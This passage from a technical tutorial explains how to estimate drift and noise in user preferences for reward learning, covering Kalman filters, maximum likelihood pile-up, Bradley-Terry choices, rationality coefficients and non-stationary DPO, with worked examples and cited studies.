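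Estimating drift takes more data than estimating noise, and the length of the gap between repeats matters more than the number of repeats. Suppose r = 1 and q = 0.02 per day, and we want the estimated drift to be two standard errors above zero. If we compare same-session repeats with repeats after 30 days, we need about 240 of each. With repeats after 90 days, we need only about 46 of each. Using about two thirds of the repeats for the long gap is slightly more efficient, because differences across long gaps vary more. Most individual users can't provide this many repeats, but a few dozen users together easily can.

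Repeats after a long gap are also more useful than they seem, because the new answer shows what the user wants now. Repeats in the same session add less, although averaging the two answers reduces noise. *Rate it again* (2009) proposes using re-ratings this way to make recommendations more accurate. This makes most sense when the learner needs to know one person's opinion of a few particular items. If the learner is fitting a general reward function, a new comparison is usually more informative than a repeat, because its answer is about as noisy but covers a different pair of replies.

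The questions repeated to estimate r and q should be chosen at random. If a learner repeats a question only when it gets an answer it predicted was unlikely, most of the answers it checks will be mistakes. Suppose a user has fixed tastes and picks the reply they prefer with probability p = 0.8. If they are asked again only after picking the reply they like less, they will switch 80% of the time and seem to change their mind constantly.

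## Estimating how fast preferences move and how noisy answers are

Without repeated questions, a developer usually has only a long series of ratings of different replies. Once a reward model has accounted for the differences between the replies, the remaining variation in the ratings may roughly follow the local-level model from the first section. In principle, a series that follows this model is enough to estimate both the drift variance q and the noise variance r.

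Engineers often skip this step. Mohan, Naik and colleagues (2015) remark in *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics* that most people who work with Kalman filters tweak the noise settings by hand, and that no procedure for choosing them has become routine. Tweaking is easier when someone can check the results against the truth, as with an aircraft's position, but nobody can look up a user's true preference.

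### Changes between successive ratings

The quickest method uses the change from each rating to the next. This change contains one step of drift and two errors:

yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = wₜ + eₜ − eₜ₋₁

The variance of the changes is therefore q + 2r. Neighbouring changes share one error with opposite signs, so their covariance is −r. If the changes have a variance of 2.25 and a covariance of −1, then r = 1 and q = 2.25 − 2 = 0.25. The steady gain is 0.39 by the formula in the first section.

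Even in this easy case, the method needs a lot of data. With 100 ratings, the estimate of q has a standard error of about 0.32, which is larger than q itself. With 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 0.10.

Slow drift is much harder to detect. When q/r = 0.01, the correlation between neighbouring changes is −0.4975 (as in the first section), compared with −0.5 without drift. With 100 ratings, the correlation's sampling error is about 0.07, or 28 times that difference. Reducing the error to half the difference would take about 320,000 ratings, or one a day for almost 900 years. With 100 ratings, the estimate of q is negative nearly half the time.

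The same 100 ratings give us a better chance of detecting drift if we compare answers that are further apart. If r = 1 and q = 0.01, and we subtract the average of the first 50 ratings from the average of the last 50, noise contributes 0.04 to the variance of the difference and drift contributes 0.33. The typical difference is about 0.6, compared with 0.2 from noise alone, so a 5% significance test would detect the drift about half the time.

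Comparing halves still ignores some of the information in the data. If a preference rose in the middle of the series and then came back down, the two averages would be almost equal.

### Maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood uses all the gaps at once. It looks for the values of q and r that make the observed ratings most probable, and the Kalman filter does most of the work:

1. Choose trial values for q and r.
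2. Run the filter through the ratings. Before each rating, it predicts a value m, with a variance F = V + q + r for how far the rating may fall from m.
3. Score the rating with −½(log 2πF + (y − m)²/F), the logarithm of its probability density under that prediction.
4. Add up the scores, and try other values of q and r until the total stops rising.

A large F reduces the penalty for big surprises but lowers the score of every accurate prediction. We need to search only over the ratio s = q/r, because the predictions depend only on that ratio. For any given ratio, we can calculate the best r directly from the size of the surprises.

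Three ratings can show how the scores separate drift from noise. Suppose we know nothing about a user beforehand, and their ratings are 0, 2 and 2. With the best-fitting r for each value of s, these ratings are 1.09 times as probable under s = 1 as under s = 0. If the ratings are instead 0, 2 and 0, they are 1.22 times as probable under s = 0 as under s = 1. The scores therefore favour drift when a jump lasts and noise when it reverses. Three ratings give only weak evidence, but the evidence multiplies over hundreds of ratings.

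When q = 0.25 and r = 1, maximum likelihood estimation from 100 ratings gives a standard error of about 0.11 for q. The method based on successive changes would need about nine times as many ratings to reach the same standard error.

### Estimates of exactly zero

When a preference drifts slowly, maximum likelihood often estimates the drift variance q as exactly zero, which econometricians call pile-up. Because a variance can't be negative, the search stops at zero if a user's ratings happen to wander a little less than usual.

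Stock and Watson (1998), in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, calculated how often this happens. The frequency depends on λ, which in the local-level model is the number of observations times √(q/r). A λ of 10 means that q/r is 0.01 with 100 ratings and 0.0001 with 1,000 ratings.

They compared two versions of maximum likelihood. One fits the starting preference to the data as another unknown number. The other averages over all possible starting preferences, which amounts to starting the filter with a huge variance V. The last column of the table shows one of their own estimators.

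| q/r with 100 ratings | λ | Zero estimates, fitted start | Zero estimates, averaged start | Zero estimates, median-unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 96% | 66% | 50% |
| 0.0004 | 2 | 88% | 57% | 43% |
| 0.0025 | 5 | 65% | 35% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 10 | 30% | 13% | 9% |
| 0.04 | 20 | 7% | 2% | 1% |

These are large-sample results, mostly from simulated series of 500 observations, so they are approximate for 100 ratings. The choice of starting assumption still clearly matters. For a user with q/r = 0.01, averaging over the starting value reduces the chance of a false zero from 30% to 13% and is no harder to program.

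An estimate of zero is also weak evidence that there is no drift. The version with an averaged start returns zero 66% of the time when the preference is fixed and 57% of the time when q/r = 0.0004.

### The median-unbiased estimator

Stock and Watson's remedy starts with a test for drift. One version splits the series at every date except those near the ends, and computes an F statistic comparing the averages before and after each split. The largest of these statistics tends to grow with λ.

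Stock and Watson simulated this statistic for many values of λ and recorded the median for each. To estimate λ, a researcher computes the statistic from the data and looks up the λ whose median matches it. This estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is too high half the time and too low half the time. By contrast, when λ = 5, the maximum likelihood estimate is too low 77% of the time if the starting value is fitted and 64% of the time if it is averaged over.

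If the statistic is 5.0 for a user with 100 ratings, the lookup table gives λ = 4.18, so q/r = (4.18/100)² = 0.0017 and the steady gain is about 0.04. A statistic of 11.8 would give λ = 10, and any statistic below 3.2 gives λ = 0.

The estimator can therefore still return zero, and does so half the time when there is no drift. Up to about λ = 4, it is roughly as accurate as the better version of maximum likelihood, but it uses data less efficiently when drift is fast. At λ = 20, maximum likelihood needs only 40% as many observations to have the same chance of landing within half of the true value (on the scale of standard deviations). A sensible rule would be to use the lookup table when tests for drift are inconclusive, and maximum likelihood when they clearly detect drift.

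### Half a century of American growth

Stock and Watson applied both approaches to the growth of US output per person from 1947 to 1995. Quarterly growth is very noisy, and economists wanted to know whether the underlying trend had slowed. Detecting a slow change in a user's taste from erratic ratings is the same problem.

Maximum likelihood with a fitted start estimated the drift as exactly zero, which implies a constant trend of 1.80% a year. With an averaged start, the trend fell only from 1.91% in the 1950s to 1.68% in the early 1990s. With the largest of six median-unbiased estimates, it fell from 2.25% to 1.36%.

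That slowdown is the paper's best-known result, but it depends on which of the six tests one uses to estimate drift. The largest estimate was λ = 4.1, while the test that splits the series gave 0.8 and another gave zero. None of the tests rejected a constant trend even at the 10% level, but this is weak evidence that the trend is constant, because the tests detect drift of λ = 4 only about a quarter of the time. The 90% interval around the largest estimate ran from zero to nearly five times that estimate.

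A user who gave one rating a week for almost four years would produce a series of the same length. If their taste changed as slowly as American growth did, we should again expect a plausible range that includes zero.

### When the noise estimate goes to zero

Pile-up makes drifting preferences look fixed, but a slightly more general model can fail in the opposite direction. In *State-space models' dirty little secrets*, Auger-Méthé, Field and colleagues (2015) studied this model, which adds a persistence parameter α and which Salamanca used for the Dutch survey. They set the persistence to 0.7 and the standard deviation of the noise to 0.1, then simulated 200 series of 100 observations for each of seven standard deviations of the drift, from 0.01 to 1. They estimated all three parameters from each series and used them to estimate the hidden state. In 29.6% of the series, the error in the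 hidden state was more than 50% larger than when they used the true parameter values.

Most of the problems occurred in series where the noise was much larger than the drift. The estimated noise in these series was often close to zero, because a constant preference reported with independent errors produces the same answers as a preference that is redrawn at every step and reported perfectly. If the search converges on the second explanation, the filter treats every answer as exact. In some of the noisiest cases, the error in the estimated hidden state was close to ten times the standard deviation of a real step.

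When Auger-Méthé and colleagues fixed the noise at its true value, the share of badly inflated errors fell from 29.6% to 5.0%. Using series of 500 observations also helped, though some problems remained. The problems were milder when they fixed the persistence, α, at 1, which gives the local-level model. This suggests that a reward learner shouldn't estimate persistence separately for each user, but could set α = 1 or take a value from long-running surveys.

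The researchers noticed the problem while tracking 15 polar bears on drifting sea ice. They wanted to separate how far each bear had walked from how far the ice had carried it, but the ice data contained large errors. For three of the bears, the model estimated these errors as almost zero, although those bears had been on the same ice as the others. The model counted the errors as walking, so the three bears seemed to have walked unusually far. Similarly, if a model estimates almost no noise for one annotator but ordinary amounts for colleagues on the same task, it may be counting that annotator's noise as changes in preference.

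### Correlations between prediction errors

Autocovariance least squares is an alternative to maximum likelihood that doesn't require a particular distribution for the noise. We pick any reasonable gain K, run the filter with it, and record the prediction errors. If K isn't the best gain for this user, the errors are correlated, and the pattern of correlation reveals q and r. In the local-level model, the errors have variance C₀ and neighbouring errors have covariance C₁:

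C₀ = (q + K²r) / (K(2 − K)) + r

C₁ = (1 − K)(q + K²r) / (K(2 − K)) − Kr

For any K, these are two linear equations in q and r. For K = 0.5 they simplify to C₀ = 4(q + r)/3 and C₁ = (2q − r)/3. If we measure C₀ = 1.667 and C₁ = −0.167, then q + r = 1.25 and 2q − r = −0.5, which gives q = 0.25 and r = 1 again.

Setting K = 1 means predicting that each rating will equal the last one. The prediction errors are then the changes between successive ratings, so the method from the start of this section is a special case. A lower gain works better for slow drift because the drift has time to build up in the errors. With K = 0.1, the correlation between neighbouring errors is −0.05 if the preference is fixed and −0.005 if q/r = 0.01. This difference is 18 times as large as for successive changes. Errors further apart also contain information, so the full method measures covariances at many gaps and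 finds the q and r that fit them best. It doesn't allow negative variances, so it can return a zero as well.

*Outlier-robust Autocovariance Least Square Estimation via Iteratively Reweighted Least Square* (Li and Deng, 2026) points out that the standard method is very sensitive to outliers. If r = 1 and a slip puts one of a user's 100 ratings off by 10, the estimate of r from successive changes roughly doubles, which makes the user's other ratings look less reliable than they are. Li and Deng drop the most extreme prediction errors and give less weight to covariances that fit badly. In their simulations with outliers, this made the errors in the estimated variances more than a hundred times smaller.

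Unrecorded influences cause a deeper problem. Kong, Sukkarieh and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Noise Covariances of Linear Gaussian Systems with Unknown Inputs* that when a system also responds to inputs about which nothing is known, autocovariance least squares can't determine q and r together, or even one of them when the other is known. They leave open whether other methods could. For a reward learner, such an input might be an unlogged change in the rating instructions or page layout. Recording these changes makes the input known and takes much less work than any statistical remedy.

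### Priors, pooling and repeats

A Bayesian method starts from a prior, a probability distribution over plausible values of q, and updates it with the ratings. If the prior gives no weight to q = 0, the estimate can't be exactly zero. Ito, Noda and Wada (2017), in *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, note that several studies prefer Bayesian methods partly because they suffer less from pile-up. They replace the filter with one large regression and find that pile-up is negligible. But the regression works well only if the researcher chooses a version that suits the rough size of q/r, which requires some prior knowledge.

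The surveys and retests of economic preferences suggested a q/r between about 0.001 and 0.01 for one question a week. A reasonable starting prior would be centred on 0.003 and allow for values ten times higher or lower. One user's ratings may not change it much. Suppose a developer considers 0.0004 and 0.01 equally likely, and maximum likelihood with an averaged start estimates q/r as zero after 100 ratings. By Stock and Watson's table, this would happen 57% of the time under the slower drift and 13% under the faster one, so the probability of the faster drift would fall from 50% to 19%.

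A vague prior can hide the problem. When Auger-Méthé and colleagues fitted their simulated series with a Bayesian program, no estimates were zero and most results looked well behaved, but many were still biased. Rerunning the analysis with a different prior is a useful check. If the estimate of q changes with the prior, the ratings contain little information about q.

Pooling ratings across users gives us more information. Suppose many users share q = 0.01 and r = 1, and each has given 100 ratings. If we use only the changes between successive ratings, we need about 3,200 users before the estimate of q is two standard errors above zero, but we need only about ten if we compare each user's first 50 ratings with their last 50.

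Pooling works by adding up the users' log-likelihoods and finding the one shared q that maximizes the total. Averaging separate estimates works badly because many of them are zero and a few are far too high. A multilevel model instead gives each user their own q, drawn from a distribution that the model also estimates. Estimates for users with few ratings then stay close to the typical value, while those for users with long histories can move away from it. But a user whose preferences really are changing quickly will look typical until they have given a lot of ratings.

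Auger-Méthé and colleagues suggest using one noise variance for all their bears but a separate drift variance for each. This suits bears on the same ice better than it suits people, who differ in how carefully they answer. If the shared noise variance r is too low for a careless user, some of that user's noise will count as drift.

Repeated questions solve this by measuring r for the people concerned. They should help most when the noise differs between users or when the model also has to estimate persistence, as in the simulations where fixing the noise removed most of the bad results. They help much less with pile-up. In the local-level model with q/r = 0.01, 100 ratings already determine r to within about 15%. Stock and Watson's percentages come from a large-sample theory in which r is effectively known, and estimates of zero still occur. They occur because one user's preference takes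 only one path, which may happen to wander very little. A more precise estimate of r can't fix that, but more users or a longer record can.

### Changing behaviour or changing noise

All these methods assume that q and r stay constant. Macroeconomists have argued for years about what happens when they don't. In a 2001 study of American inflation, unemployment and interest rates, Cogley and Sargent predicted each variable from its recent past, using coefficients that drifted as random walks, as the hidden preference does in the local-level model. They assumed that the variance of the shocks to the economy was constant. They found that inflation had become much more persistent in the 1970s and less so afterwards, and linked this to changes in monetary policy.

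Christopher Sims objected in a published comment that "time-varying variances are hard to distinguish from parameter variation". The 1970s may have had bigger shocks. The model could not represent a change in the size of shocks, so it might have fit the turbulent years by changing the coefficients. James Stock made the same criticism in a second comment, and his own median-unbiased estimates showed that inflation was about equally persistent throughout the period.

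Sims also pointed out that Cogley and Sargent had plotted filtered estimates, which use only the data available up to each date. These estimates move even when nothing in the economy changes, because new data keep revising them. A reward learner's running estimates also move when preferences stay the same, for the same reason. A developer who wants to know whether a past preference changed should use smoothed estimates, which also use later answers.

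Cogley and Sargent (2003), in *Drifts and Volatilities*, found the criticism reasonable and fitted a model in which both the coefficients and the shock variances could change. The variances had changed a lot. For example, the typical shock to unemployment had shrunk by about 60% since the late 1950s. But much of the drift in the coefficients remained, nearly all of it along three of 21 possible directions.

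They also had to explain why other researchers' tests had found no drift. They simulated data from their own model, in which the coefficients drift, and ran the tests on it. Most of the tests detected the drift in fewer than 30% of the samples. One test of the inflation equation detected it in 71%, and on the real data that test rejected constant coefficients at the 1% level.

This reply shows that the earlier tests were weak evidence against drift, but it provides less support for drift, since the simulations assumed the model was right. The estimated drift also depended on the prior. Cogley and Sargent chose a prior that implied very little drift but gave it as little weight as possible, and they say more weight would have made the estimated drift negligible. They advise caution about evidence for or against drift.

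Later studies haven't settled the matter. QuantEcon's *Drifts and Volatilities*, an online lecture that re-creates the analysis, describes a 2006 study by Sims and Zha in which the best-fitting model let only the variances change. Primiceri found in 2005 that monetary policy had changed, but with small effects on the rest of the economy.

### The tired annotator

A tired annotator can cause the same confusion. Suppose their preferences stay fixed all day, but their noise variance rises from 1 in the morning to 4 in the late afternoon. A learner that measured r in the morning and then held it fixed would make the mistake Sims described. The variance of the change from one answer to the next rises from 2 to 8, and with r fixed at 1, the learner can fit this only by setting q to 6. Its gain would then be 0.87, so it would move its estimate 87% of the way toward each new answer, including the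 careless ones.

The covariance between neighbouring changes reveals the mistake:

| | Variance of changes | Covariance of neighbouring changes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning (q = 0, r = 1) | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Tired (q = 0, r = 4) | 8 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Changing preferences (q = 6, r = 1) | 8 | −1 | −0.125 |

A hundred afternoon ratings would easily distinguish the last two rows. A smaller rise in noise would be harder to tell from slow drift.

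Estimating a single r for the whole day isn't a full solution either. Suppose the annotator gives 100 ratings and is tired only for the last ten. The average noise variance is then 1.3, which is far too low for those ten. If we use it to test whether their average differs from that of the first 90, we will get false alarms 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

The remedy is to let r vary as well. Cogley and Sargent let the logarithm of each shock variance follow its own random walk, which is flexible but needs a lot of data. Tiredness is more predictable than economic shocks, so a simpler model could make r depend on how long someone has been working, with the same curve for all annotators. Repeating a few questions late in the shift would show whether the curve is right. The model should also allow for a bias towards short replies that annotators may develop when tired, because adjusting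 r won't remove it.

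## Tracking a changing reward from choices between two options

The methods in the last section work on numerical ratings, but people who help train chat assistants mostly see two replies and pick one. A pick shows which reply the user preferred, but not by how much. We can still let the hidden preference x drift with variance q per step, and change only the equation for the answers. Let yₜ be 1 if the user picks the long reply and 0 if they pick the short one. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

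P(yₜ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−xₜ))

### A choice as a weak rating

The Kalman filter is exact only for Gaussian errors, so choices require an approximation. The extended Kalman filter replaces the logistic curve with a straight line that touches it at the current estimate. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the most probable value of x. A single step of either one gives the same update:

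1. Add the drift, so that the variance V grows to W = V + q. The estimate m stays the same.
2. Predict the chance of a long pick, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).
3. Reduce the variance to V = 1 / (1/W + p(1 − p)).
4. Move the estimate to m + V(y − p).

Suppose m = −2 and W = 1, so the predicted chance that the user picks the long reply is 12%. If they pick it, the estimate rises to −1.20. If they pick the short reply, as expected, the estimate falls only to −2.11.

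The term p(1 − p) in step 3 is the information in the choice. For a numerical rating with noise variance r, that term would be 1/r, so a choice gives as much information as a rating with variance 1 / (p(1 − p)). This variance is lowest, at 4, when the two replies are equally likely to win. It rises to 6.25 when one of them wins 80% of the time, and to 51 when one wins 98% of the time.

Tracking from choices is therefore slower. For a user with q = 0.01 who rates replies with r = 1, the steady gain and the remaining error variance are both 0.095. If the same user instead makes choices with p near 0.8, the gain falls to 0.039 and the error variance rises to 0.245.

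One step is a poor approximation when the learner is very uncertain. With m = −2 and W = 4, one step after a long pick moves the estimate to +0.48, but the most probable value of x is exactly 0. Repeating the step from each new estimate corrects the overshoot. Zhou and Biyik (2026) repeat it five times per choice in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*.

A real reward function has many features. Let θ be the list of their weights, Σ the matrix of variances and covariances of the estimated weights after adding drift, and d the difference in features between the two replies. The predicted reward difference is θ·d, and the update becomes

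new Σ = (Σ⁻¹ + p(1 − p)·d·dᵀ)⁻¹

new θ = θ + (new Σ)·d·(y − p)

Each weight can have its own drift variance. For a user who starts to want detail but still cares about accuracy, the weight on length can move freely while the weight on accuracy hardly moves.

The limit of 4 applies to the reward difference between the two replies, not to the weights. If a user's weight on length is 1 and the replies differ only in length, by d units, the information about the weight is d²p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the user picks the longer reply. This is 0.20 for d = 1, peaks at 0.44 for d = 2.4, and drops to 0.09 for d = 6. This weight is therefore easiest to learn from pairs where the user picks the longer reply about 92% of the time.

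Chess has the same problem, since players' skills change and each game shows only who won. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) treats skill as the hidden state and results as the observations. There, the Glicko chess rating is an extended Kalman filter, and setting its drift rate to zero gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) analyses the older Elo rating in a similar way. Elo changes a player's score by a fixed multiple of y − p, like a filter whose variance has stopped changing.

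Duffield and colleagues warn that estimates of current skill can be poor if the model's parameters are wrong. We can estimate q from choices by maximum likelihood, as with ratings. Each predicted probability should allow for uncertainty about x, which pulls it towards 50%. A good approximation is to divide m by √(1 + πW/8) before computing p. With m = −2 and W = 1, the predicted chance of a long pick is 16% rather than 12%.

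The search covers only q, because the Bradley-Terry model already determines the noise. But a choice contains less information than a rating, so the estimate of q is exactly zero more often. With q = 0.01 and p near 0.8, an estimate of zero is as likely with about 250 choices as with 100 ratings of variance 1.

### Weaker preferences or noisier answers

We don't have to estimate the noise in choices because the model uses it as the unit of reward. A more general version adds a consistency coefficient β, which many papers call rationality:

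P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

With β = 0 the person picks at random, and with a very large β they always pick the better reply. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the usual model sets β to 1 and that choices alone can't identify it. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* that this is because multiplying every reward by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, the person picks the better reply 88% of the time whether the reward difference is 2 with β = 1 or 4 with β = 0.5.

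Suppose a user who picked the short reply 88% of the time now picks it 73% of the time. Their preference for short replies may have halved, or they may be answering half as consistently as before. If they instead start picking the long reply 73% of the time, a change in consistency can't explain it, because no positive β reverses which reply is picked more often. A reversal of preference is therefore much easier to detect from choices than a weakening.

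A second feature can help show whether the preference for short replies has weakened or β has fallen. Suppose the same user had been picking accurate replies over inaccurate ones 95% of the time. If β had halved, that share would have dropped to 81%. If it is still 95%, the preference for short replies has probably weakened. This check assumes that the user is equally consistent about both features, which may not hold if accuracy is much easier to judge than length.

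The scale problem matters little when a learner tracks one user whose consistency is constant. The filter then tracks βx, whose drift variance is β²q. The ratio of this drift to the noise in the choices determines the gain, so we never need to estimate β separately.

Confusing an annotator's consistency with the strength of their preference does more harm when consistency changes. If an annotator's consistency, β, halves every afternoon, an estimate of −2 in the morning should become −1 by evening and return to −2 the next day. Tiredness makes ratings more scattered, but in choices it looks like a fading preference. To model this, a learner needs to record the time of day or the length of the session.

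Consistency also differs between people. Shejole and colleagues estimate a separate β for each crowd worker. It ranges from 1 for a perfect annotator, through 0 for someone who clicks at random, to −1 for someone who systematically picks the worse option. Their algorithm estimates the rewards and these coefficients together, without test questions whose answers are known. It sets the scale by adjusting the rewards to the same average size after each round of estimation.

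The method assumes that all workers share one reward function that never changes. If most workers like short replies, a careful worker who likes long ones will get a negative β, as if they were an adversary. A worker who switches from short to long replies halfway through will get a β near zero, like a spammer. Fixing the size of the rewards leaves their sign undetermined, so the method also needs the earlier assumption that people mostly pick what they prefer.

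Money can provide a unit for measuring reward. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) first estimates people's costs multiplied by their β, then adds known payments to the options and estimates β from how the payments change people's choices. For example, if adding one dollar to an option raises its βR by 0.5, then two replies whose βR differs by 2 differ in value by four dollars. This works only if a dollar is worth the same to the user each time, and asking someone using a chat assistant to weigh payments would be odd.

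Kaufmann and colleagues describe another kind of inconsistency besides a low β, in which people follow the Bradley-Terry model 90% of the time and otherwise pick at random. Careless clicks then occur equally often on easy and hard pairs. This changes the update a lot when a pick is very surprising. For a user with m = −6, a long pick would push the estimate up by nearly the full variance V under the Bradley-Terry model alone. If 10% of picks are random, the push is about 23 times weaker, because a random click is a much more likely explanation.

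### Estimating consistency for each type of feedback

People can also show what they want by demonstrating a task or stopping a robot, and they may be less consistent with some types of feedback than with others. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) tests whether it helps to estimate β separately for each type. In a calibration phase, the researchers gave people a reward function that the learner already knew and asked them to respond as if it were their own. This gets around the scale problem because only β is left to estimate.

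Simulations on small grids estimated β from five responses for each of four known reward functions, then learned a new reward from five more responses. When the simulated people were very inconsistent, estimating β worked much better than assuming β = 1, and nearly as well as knowing the true β.

Overestimating consistency did much more damage than underestimating it. Suppose the true reward favours A over B by 1, and the person picks B by mistake. If the learner assumes β = 1, the probability of this pick under the true reward is 27%. If it assumes β = 10, the probability is 0.005%, so a single mistake makes the true reward look almost impossible. Underestimating β mainly makes the learner more cautious. Ghosal and colleagues also prove that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains a best-fitting explanation of their choices whatever β the learner assumes.

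They also simulated people with systematic biases. Estimating β helped with people who were short-sighted or who focused on the most intense moments, but not with people who were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. β is a single measure of consistency, so it can't represent every kind of mistake.

The value of β also affects which feedback is worth requesting. A demonstration can contain more information than a comparison because the person chooses among many possible actions. In simulations, demonstrations were more informative when people were consistent, but comparisons were more informative when they were inconsistent, even with the same β for both types.

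A study with seven people gave similar results. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, using controls that were deliberately slippery to make demonstrating difficult. Estimating β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Estimating β was especially helpful when the robot chose which type of feedback to request.

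Seven people is a very small sample, and the calibration may overestimate how consistent people are when they answer for themselves. Someone following an assigned reward function already knows what to want, so their mistakes come from misjudging the options or handling the controls badly. Someone answering for themselves may also be unsure what they prefer. Overestimating consistency is more harmful than underestimating it. Repeating a sample of ordinary questions would help show how large the overestimate is.

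### Discounting old comparisons

The best-developed method for drifting preferences in language models doesn't use a filter. Son and colleagues adapt direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function. DPO instead calculates a reply's reward from how much training has raised its probability. Their version, non-stationary DPO or NS-DPO, starts from a dynamic Bradley-Terry model in which the reward depends on time. It then estimates only the current reward, by minimising

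− Σ γ^age × log P(preferred reply over the other)

where γ is a discount between 0 and 1 and the age is in steps. With γ = 0.95, a comparison that is 45 steps old has a tenth of the weight of a new one. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

As the first section showed, a steady-state Kalman filter for ratings also discounts old answers exponentially. The matching discount factor is 1 − K, which is 0.905 when q/r = 0.01.

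For choices, the match is approximate, with 1 / (p(1 − p)) in place of r. The table uses this match to show how much drift a given discount implies for close comparisons, where each choice gives as much information as a rating with variance 4.

| Discount per step | Implied q, one choice per step | Typical change in x over 100 steps | Implied q, ten choices per step | Typical change in x over 100 steps |
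|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 7.2 | 0.051 | 2.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.044 | 2.1 | 0.0044 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.011 | 1.0 | 0.0011 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.0004 | 0.20 | 0.00004 | 0.06 |

A change of 2 takes a user from having no preference to picking one side 88% of the time. With one choice per day, a daily discount of 0.9 implies that changes of this size are normal within about three months. The implied drift also depends on how much data arrives, so a developer who starts collecting more comparisons per day should lower the discount, even if users' tastes change no faster.

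Discounting and filtering give different results when answers arrive irregularly. Suppose a user gives one rating a day, with r = 1 and a discount of 0.95, and then stops for 60 days. With discounting, the next rating gets 52% of the total weight, more than all the old ratings together. A Kalman filter with the matching drift variance gives it 17%, because the filter only adds 60 days of drift to its uncertainty, while discounting shrinks the old evidence exponentially. Son and colleagues avoid this case by assuming a minimum number of comparisons at every step. Individual users don't answer that regularly, so a filter suits them better.

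All the drift in their experiments is simulated. In one set, preferences shift gradually over 100 steps from those of survey respondents in the United States to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. In another, the labels come from one reward model until a certain step, then from a different one. They trained Llama 2, a language model with seven billion parameters, on these comparisons and tested whether it predicted the preferences at the end of the period.

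When opinions changed gradually, NS-DPO predicted over 60% of preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that ignore time. Its lead grew to as much as 20 points when preferences on most pairs switched suddenly late in the data. Adding the time step to the prompt without discounting made little difference.

NS-DPO also did as well as ordinary DPO when preferences never changed. This is not very surprising, because the dataset's 10,000 comparisons still had a total weight of about 2,000 after discounting. With 100 comparisons from one user, the total weight would be about 20, and discounting would reduce precision much more noticeably.

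The method doesn't estimate how fast preferences change. Most of the language-model experiments use a discount of γ = 0.95. In a third set of these experiments, where labels switch from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, the discount comes from a formula that includes the time of the switch. The formula gives 0.91 for a switch at step 51 and 0.76 for one at step 81, so comparisons from before the switch have at most about 1% of the weight of new ones. A developer with real users would not know when the switch happens. But in a smaller synthetic experiment, the final accuracy was about the same for any discount between 0.5 and 0.9.

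Son and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained model's expected reward falls short of the best possible. They don't assume a random walk. Preferences can change in any way, as long as the total distance they move is at most B, which the developer has to know in advance. For d features and T steps, the theory sets

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

In the synthetic experiment, where a preference with eight features rotates by 90 degrees, this gives about 0.94. For a fixed B, the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with only four times as much under standard results for a fixed reward.

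The bound is of little use for a user whose preferences never stop drifting. In the local-level model, the total distance they drift grows in proportion to the length of the record, so the bound grows with more data. The formula also gives a lower discount than the one that matches the filter, because it has to allow for drift that always goes in the same direction. For a single feature with q = 0.01 and one close comparison per step, the formula gives 0.72, while the discount that matches the filter is 0.95.

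### Filters for corrections, ratings and neural networks

*Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) uses an extended Kalman filter for a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. The robot shows its planned path, the user corrects it, and the filter updates the weights on features such as passing over a laptop or a table. If the user pushes the arm away from a laptop that stands near a table, the correction doesn't show whether they also want the arm to avoid the table, so the filter assigns high uncertainty to the table's weight. The robot can then plan a path that will reveal the user's preference, or stay away from the table until the uncertainty is resolved.

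Losey and O'Malley's model includes both drift and noise, but they set the variances in advance. They describe preferences as "noisily constant" and use the drift term for people who don't know exactly what they want. By the definition used earlier, that could be a constructed preference rather than drift.

The simulated users gave biased corrections, moving only the point on the path that was furthest from where they wanted it. The filter learned faster than an older method whose learning rate matched the filter's average gain, so the advantage probably came from adjusting each weight according to its own uncertainty. Because the users' preferences were fixed, the experiment doesn't show how well the filter follows a real change.

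Research on recommendation systems has gone further in estimating drift. These systems often describe each user and each film by a short list of numbers and predict a rating from how well the two lists match. A collaborative Kalman filter lets these lists change over time and uses everyone's ratings to learn about the films.

Sun, Varshney and Subbian (2011), in *Dynamic Matrix Factorization*, estimate both the drift variance and the noise variance. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the users' paths with the current variances and choosing the variances that best fit those paths. It converged in about 10 to 20 rounds on simulated data with 500 users and about 50 ratings per user. But the data followed the model exactly. The drift variance was also half the noise variance, while in the difficult cases from the last section it is closer to one hundredth.

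Gultekin and Paisley (2015), in *A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes*, applied a similar filter to 100 million Netflix ratings and 10 million from MovieLens. They estimated one drift variance for all users and another for all films. They set the noise in advance, which also fixes the scale. With 20 numbers per user, allowing drift reduced the typical prediction error on Netflix from 0.871 to 0.853 stars, about 2%. The improvement on MovieLens was similar.

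This is some of the better evidence that modelling drift helps with real users, but it doesn't show that their tastes changed. The films' descriptions could drift too, and a change in how someone uses the five stars would also count as drift. The version without drift went through the ratings only once and gave its early estimates more and more weight, so allowing drift may have helped partly by letting the filter correct early mistakes. When Gultekin and Paisley plotted individual users' predicted ratings over time, most showed no clear change in taste.

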